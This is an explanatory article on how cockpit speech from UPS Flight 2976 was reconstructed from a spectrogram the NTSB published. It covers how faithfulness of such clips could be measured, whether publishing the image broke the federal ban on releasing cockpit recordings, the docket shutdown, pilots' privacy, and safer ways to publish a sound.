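Wrong settings in a reconstruction can make a voice sound calmer than it was. If the colour scale covers 100 decibels but is read as covering 70, a shout 10 decibels louder than normal speech comes out only 7 decibels louder. If the frequency axis ends at 11 kHz but is read as ending at 8 kHz, a tense voice at 150 Hz drops to a relaxed 109 Hz. The frequency error would be noticeable because the ringing in the cockpit would also drop, from 6.35 kHz to about 4.6 kHz, but the loudness error would be harder to notice.

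Even a perfect copy of the recording would not prove that crew members who sounded calm felt calm. A frightened person can speak evenly, especially after years of practice on the radio.

The comparison with the transcript is the weakest part of the argument. A transcript has no tone of voice, so readers imagine one, and those who know that the crew died may well imagine panic. Almost any real speech could sound calm compared with that imagined panic. Manley's remark supports only the conclusion that the voices in one clip sounded less frightened than one reader had expected. That may be a fair impression of the crew, but the clip alone cannot establish that they "kept their cool", as Michigan Public put it.

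### Measuring how faithful a clip is

The usual measure for words is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose the invented sentence "please move the green box near the door" is transcribed as "please move a green box to near door". One word has changed, one is missing and one is extra, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. Six of the eight original words remain in the right order, so by the measure Chae and Son used, 75 per cent of the words are recovered.

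The two measures differ most when a recogniser invents text. If it produced 20 words for that sentence, all wrong, the error rate would be 250 per cent. Such inventions are common. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding by Barański and colleagues that one version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3 per cent of recordings without speech. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of difficult recordings, several recognisers invented text for 21.4 to 43.8 per cent of samples. Every recogniser invented "okay" and "thank you", either of which could pass for cockpit talk. Human listeners who have not seen the transcript would be a safer test.

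Intelligibility scores such as STOI, which do not need a recogniser, compare how the loudness in each frequency band rises and falls in the original and in the copy. In Chae and Son's test on clean speech, audio rebuilt from detailed spectrogram frames had a STOI score of 0.96. Audio rebuilt from one list of numbers a second still scored 0.37 to 0.44, although it conveyed almost none of the words. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean a listener would understand 40 per cent of the speech.

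Neither measure would test Manley's impression, because a clip can reproduce every word correctly but in the wrong tone. Testing it would require comparing the clip's pitch, loudness and syllable lengths with those of the original recording. The NTSB has the original and could publish the scores without publishing any sound.

Outsiders could still test a clip by playing it to people who have not read the transcript and counting the words they get right. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 30 seconds of audio contains at most 75 words, so each mistake would change the result by at least 1.3 percentage points. They could also record actors speaking over aircraft noise, draw a spectrogram with the same dimensions and colours as the NTSB's, and invert it. They could then compare the output with their recording, but this would test the method, not any particular clip.

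Another approach is to measure how much speech recognisers' transcripts disagree, which requires neither the original audio nor a reference transcript. Chhaglani and colleagues ran six recognisers on filtered speech. Across 1,300 combinations of recording and filter setting, disagreement among the six had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual error rate of a seventh. But words that two or more recognisers agreed on were correct only 61.3 per cent of the time, so agreement is better evidence that speech is recoverable than that any one word is right.

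Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for the Flight 2976 clips. The NTSB has not quantified how accurate the "approximations" are, and Manley, who judged the audio by ear, had also read the transcript.

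## Whether publishing the picture released the recording

The law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit recordings, but the agency published a spectrogram from which people recovered cockpit speech. Whether it broke the law depends on whether a spectrogram counts as part of a recording. Congress has never addressed spectrograms, and no known court ruling has either.

### What the statute forbids

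Under section 1114(c) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB "may not disclose publicly any part of" a cockpit voice or video recording from an accident it investigates. The ban also covers transcripts of what flight crew and ground stations said to one another.

The law makes an exception for transcripts, requiring the NTSB to publish the parts it decides are relevant to the accident. It must do this at the public hearing if it holds one, and otherwise when most of the other factual reports go into the docket. The NTSB therefore had to publish the relevant parts of the Flight 2976 transcript at its May hearing. The exception does not mention graphs of sound, so it did not require the NTSB to publish the spectrogram.

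Section 1114(a) requires the NTSB to supply copies of most other records at reasonable cost to anyone who asks, unless one of several exceptions applies. The agency is barred from publishing a spectrogram if it is part of a recording. Otherwise, it may have to release the spectrogram on request unless it has another ground for refusing, such as the privacy exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

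### How the ban came about

Congress imposed the ban in *Public Law 97-309* (1982), an act whose main purpose was to extend an aviation insurance programme. Michigan Public traces the law to Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, but that flight crashed on takeoff in Dallas in August 1988, six years after the ban was imposed.

The 1982 law restrained the Board but did not mention courts, and in August 1989 a Texas judge's order led to the release of the Flight 1141 tape, which was then broadcast. The crash had killed 14 people, but the pilots survived. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), the tape covered the last 30 minutes of the flight. The crew joked on the taxiway that a crash would one day make their conversation public, and the tape ended with a scream and the sound of the aircraft breaking apart.

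The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, threatened to tell its members to switch off their recorders. It backed down when government officials promised to seek a law against such releases. The NTSB's members voted 5 to 0 to express regret at the judge's order and condemned the broadcast as "lurid entertainment", the Los Angeles Times reported the next day.

Congress responded with the *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990*, which repeated the ban and restricted access through the courts. Under the act, a party to a lawsuit can obtain a cockpit recording only if the judge first reviews it in private and finds that the party cannot get a fair trial from the transcripts alone. The judge must limit the recording's use to that case, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. In his signing statement, President George Bush (1990) supported protecting the recordings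 from "sensationalism", but also wanted courts to give litigants prompt and complete disclosure.

| Year | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Forbade the Board to release cockpit recordings, and required it to publish relevant parts of the transcript within 60 days of the accident |
| 1990 | Replaced the 60-day limit with the present timing, and restricted access through the courts |
| 2000 | Extended the ban to cockpit video and to recorders in trains, ships and road vehicles |
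| 2018 | Required the Board to publish relevant still images from video, after protecting anything that readily identifies a person |

Under the 1982 rule, the Flight 2976 transcript would have been due by 3 January 2026, more than four months before the hearing.

### The picture as part of the recording

The case against the NTSB has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The NTSB may not publish any part of a recording of crew speech.
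2. Anything from which people can recover some of the recorded speech is part of the recording, whatever its format.
3. People can recover some of the crew's speech from the spectrogram.
4. The NTSB therefore may not publish the spectrogram.

The first premise follows the statute closely. In the 1982 act, the words "of oral communications" applied to both recordings and transcripts. In the current wording they may apply only to transcripts, and the ban would then cover every sound on the recorder, including the ringing. The argument holds on either reading if the picture contains speech.

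Most of the disagreement is over the premise about format. An MP3 file, like a spectrogram, consists of numbers that software computed from the original sound. It leaves out some of the detail, and nobody can hear it without a program that turns the numbers back into a waveform. Yet an agency that published an MP3 of a cockpit recording could hardly call it an analysis. One person replied to the NTSB's statement on X that the agency did release cockpit audio, "just in a weird file format."

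Another reply recalled an intern at the US Naval Research Laboratory who, in about 1990, decoded a voice from a waveform printed on a visitor's business card. The story is only an anecdote, but it is possible, because a waveform drawn in fine enough detail shows the value of each audio sample, and someone with a scanner can turn those values back into sound.

The premise sets no minimum amount of speech. A graph of overall loudness also comes from the recording, and Chae and Son's attacker matched about 1 per cent of the words from loudness alone, perhaps by luck. If that is enough, the NTSB can publish almost no graph of cockpit sound. The phrase "any part" favours a low threshold, but Congress did not say how much speech a document must contain to count as part of a recording.

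There is good evidence that people can recover speech from the picture. The NTSB described the reconstructions as approximations of cockpit audio, but it is still unknown how much speech the picture disclosed.

The 2018 amendments offer some support, by analogy, for treating a spectrogram as part of the audio recording. In the section on court access, the U.S. Code now treats a still image from a cockpit video as included in the video recording, even though a still leaves out the motion and the sound. If a spectrogram counts in the same way, the NTSB has no exception to rely on, because Congress allowed it to publish stills from video and did not mention images computed from sound.

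### The picture as an analysis

The NTSB's defenders can reply that the agency must be able to publish what it learns from a recording. Investigators got the Learjet's engine speed from its cockpit audio and the figure of 6.35 kHz from the recorder on Flight 2976, and neither number is part of a recording. On this view, a spectrogram is just a larger set of measurements, which the laboratory made to identify a tone. It contains no phase information and can't be played as it is.

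The Senate Commerce Committee's report *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000) slightly supports this reply. It describes the ban as covering "the actual voice and video recorder information", and the word "actual" suggests a distinction between what the recorder captured and what investigators conclude from it. The support is only slight because "information" is broader than "recording", and the committee was explaining the ban's extension to trains, ships and road vehicles.

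The reply is convincing for a single number or a graph that shows only the ringing. It is much weaker for a detailed picture of the whole frequency range, which also contains thousands of measurements of the crew's voices. Identifying a tone did not require those measurements, and they remain in the picture whatever the laboratory's purpose in making it. The missing phases are also a poor defence, because software can estimate them well enough to produce intelligible speech.

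A spectrogram that yields understandable speech is therefore closer to a damaged copy of the recording than to a finding about it. A court might still disagree, because Congress wrote the ban when disclosing a recording meant handing over or playing a tape, and judges may hesitate to extend it to graphs that the agency had published in good faith for years. Good faith is not an obvious defence, however, since section 1114(c) does not make the ban depend on the Board's intent.

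### Whom the law binds

Section 1114(c) restricts only the NTSB. The companion section, *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, restricts the parties to lawsuits and limits what judges may allow. Neither section forbids a member of the public to compute sound from a document the NTSB has published and to post the result.

Section 1114(c) is a rule about the NTSB's conduct, so if anyone broke it, the NTSB did. A summary in FLYING says that using AI to reconstruct the audio "violates federal law", and the OECD database entry says much the same, but both apply the rule to people it does not mention. Other laws, such as state privacy laws, might still apply to someone who posts a clip, but no lawsuit or prosecution over these clips has come to light.

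The NTSB can remove an organisation from an investigation for releasing information without approval. It removed UPS and the airline's pilots' union for doing so in 2014, during its inquiry into the crash of a UPS Airbus A300 in Birmingham, Alabama, according to AIN's *NTSB Gives FAA a Pass on Crash Investigation Info Leak* (2015). When the FAA mistakenly released preliminary information about a different accident, the NTSB only criticised it. The threat of removal works only on organisations that want to stay in an inquiry, so it would not deter a stranger posting on X.

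### The shutdown and the review

The NTSB announced the shutdown on the afternoon of 21 May, closing the dockets for thousands of investigations, most of them unrelated to cockpit sound. On 22 May it reopened the archive but withheld the dockets for 42 investigations. By 30 May the docket for Flight 2976 was public again and 41 others remained under review, according to a statement Knudson gave the US radio network NPR, whose story Michigan Public republished. The drop from 42 to 41 would fit the agency having released only the Flight 2976 docket in between, though Knudson did not confirm this.

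It is unclear whether the restored docket still contains the spectrogram. The agency did not explain what it had found in the other 41, and there seems to have been no later announcement about them.

The NTSB's statement refers to images from "investigations, including" that of Flight 2976, which could mean that people had also reconstructed audio from older dockets. The wording could equally be imprecise, since press coverage describes clips from only one flight.

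Homendy meanwhile urged X, Reddit and other sites to take the posts down, but section 1114(c) gives the NTSB no power to order their removal. The clips were still on X when Claburn wrote about them on 23 May. Some publishers chose not to spread the material. Jalopnik, for example, told readers it would not link to the recording or the spectrogram.

The NTSB still describes cockpit recordings in words. In September 2026, after an Amazon cargo plane overran a runway near Miami and five people died, ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026) reported that the agency would release a summary of the recorder's contents. FOX 35 Orlando's *Pilot warned Amazon cargo jet was too fast before deadly Miami-area crash* (2026) then gave investigators' account of one pilot's repeated warnings about speed. Neither story shows whether the agency still publishes spectrograms. The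 law seems unchanged. An online copy of the U.S. Code, checked for updates on 16 July 2026, still has the 2018 wording on still images in the section on court access, and no amendment to the ban itself has come to light.

### Privacy, consent and a public archive

Homendy gave three reasons for keeping cockpit audio secret: privacy, the integrity of investigations, and respect for the victims and their families. The transcript already discloses much of what the crew said, so what remains private is mainly how they said it. The pilots are dead, but their families still have an interest in keeping that private. A relative can decide not to read a transcript but may come across a clip on social media.

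Ben Berman, a former NTSB investigator, raised the question of pilots' consent to being recorded. Unlike most workers, pilots are recorded throughout their working day, and they accept this on the understanding that investigators will use the recordings to explain accidents. Making a clip public goes beyond that understanding, whether or not it breaks the law.

A leak could damage investigations by making pilots less willing to cooperate, since the recorder is useful only if it is running and the crew speak normally near it. ALPA's threat in 1989 shows that pilots have considered withdrawing their cooperation, but ALPA made it during a campaign for a new law. There is no evidence that any crew has changed its behaviour because of the Flight 2976 clips.

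Pilots' unions have taken the same position for decades. When NBC's *Dateline* broadcast an airline crew's final words in a programme about pilots' and controllers' English, the largest union objected, according to Aviation Week's *Pilots Angered Over CVR Tape Use*. After someone leaked a four-minute recording held by a Sicilian prosecutor, the international pilots' federation told FlightGlobal that recorders were for accident investigation only and that any other use was "morally and ethically wrong". In a debate over requiring longer recordings, ALPA cited the NTSB's legal duty to protect their privacy, One Mile at a Time reported. The agency's mistake makes that duty less reassuring and could make pilots less willing to accept longer recordings.

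The three pilots of Flight 2976 belonged to the Independent Pilots Association, the union for UPS crews. Neither that union nor the Air Line Pilots Association appears to have commented publicly on the reconstructions.

Under the NTSB's post, Matthew Keys criticized the shutdown, calling the removal of a whole repository of public records "inappropriate", whatever the reason. Another person predicted that complaints about the audio would lead the agency to keep all its investigations secret. Several commenters blamed the NTSB for publishing the image, and one argued that an agency that took privacy seriously would not have published it.

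The critics are right to hold the NTSB responsible, because it was the only party the ban restrained and it employed specialists in exactly this kind of analysis. The shutdown is easier to defend, because staff could not know which dockets held similar pictures until they had searched the archive, and most readers lost access for only about a day. But closing the archive could not recall the clips, or any older spectrograms people had already downloaded. The 41 dockets still closed at the end of May were a more serious loss, particularly because the agency had given no date for their return.

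Others in the same thread doubted that hearing a crew's last moments helps anyone understand an accident. That is a good argument against publishing the speech, but it does not apply to the ringing, which no transcript can convey and outsiders might have been able to identify.

### Safer ways to publish a sound

The NTSB could have shown the ringing without showing so much of the speech. The options below are inferences from the research on recovering speech, and the agency has not announced any of them as policy.

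The simplest way to remove intelligible speech from the picture is to crop it to a band around the main tone, say from 6.1 to 6.6 kHz. The formants that distinguish vowels are mostly below 4 kHz, so this would remove nearly everything that makes words intelligible. The hiss of an "s" would survive, along with some of the rhythm of the speech. Converting the cropped picture back into sound would give a whistle with occasional bursts of noise.

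The second tone is harder to show safely. It lies at about 2.1 kHz, among the formants and close to the 2,300 Hz resonance of the vowel in "see". A strip 500 Hz wide would include several harmonics of a low voice, and the spacing between them would reveal its pitch. A strip from 2,075 to 2,125 Hz would include at most one harmonic of a 100 Hz voice. If the pitch rose to 102 Hz, that harmonic would move from 2,100 to 2,142 Hz and leave the strip. The narrower strip would therefore show a steady tone as a continuous line and speech as scattered fragments.

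Longer frames would also help, because they blur speech but still show a steady tone clearly. Half-second frames would blur the start of the ringing by up to half a second, but this matters little because the first sign of trouble in the engine data came several seconds later. The laboratory could also state the starting time as a number.

In Chae and Son's tests, averaging the sound over whole seconds hid almost all the words, but the speaker could still be identified about 98 per cent of the time. Identifying the crew discloses little, because their names are public, but the features that identify a speaker, such as pitch range and tone of voice, are part of what the secrecy protects. In 2018 Congress addressed a similar problem when it told the Board to protect anything in a video still that readily identifies a person, living or dead.

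The NTSB could instead publish the full frequency range for moments when nobody was speaking. The ringing continued until the recording ended, and investigators know from the transcript when the crew were talking. A one-second gap would be enough to show both tones and any fainter ones above them, which might help someone recognise the source. But there may be few such gaps in an emergency, and a microphone can pick up half-heard words or breathing that a transcript leaves out.

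Before publishing the picture it chose, the laboratory could try to turn it back into sound. Staff could use several methods, including trained networks, and play the results to authorised listeners who had not read the transcript. A picture that passed this test could still become unsafe later, because the software will improve and the agency cannot withdraw saved copies. It would therefore make sense to publish less detail than the test allowed.

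Alternatively, the NTSB could give the detailed spectrogram only to the organisations taking part in the investigation, which it can remove from the investigation if they leak it. That would exclude the people an open docket is meant to reach, such as a retired mechanic who had heard the same ringing on another MD-11.

A synthetic copy of the ringing might mean more to that mechanic than any graph. The laboratory could measure the pitch and strength of each tone ten times a second and generate a new sound from those measurements. Two tones over 25 seconds would take 1,000 numbers, while a spectrogram of the same length has about 800,000 at the settings in the earlier 512-sample example. The copy would contain almost nothing of the crew's voices, only slight changes in strength where a harmonic crossed the lower tone. Listeners could compare it with the sound of equipment they knew, and the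 NTSB could publish its test recordings from the other aircraft alongside it. But listeners would have to trust the laboratory's measurements, and they could not look for a third tone that the investigators had missed.
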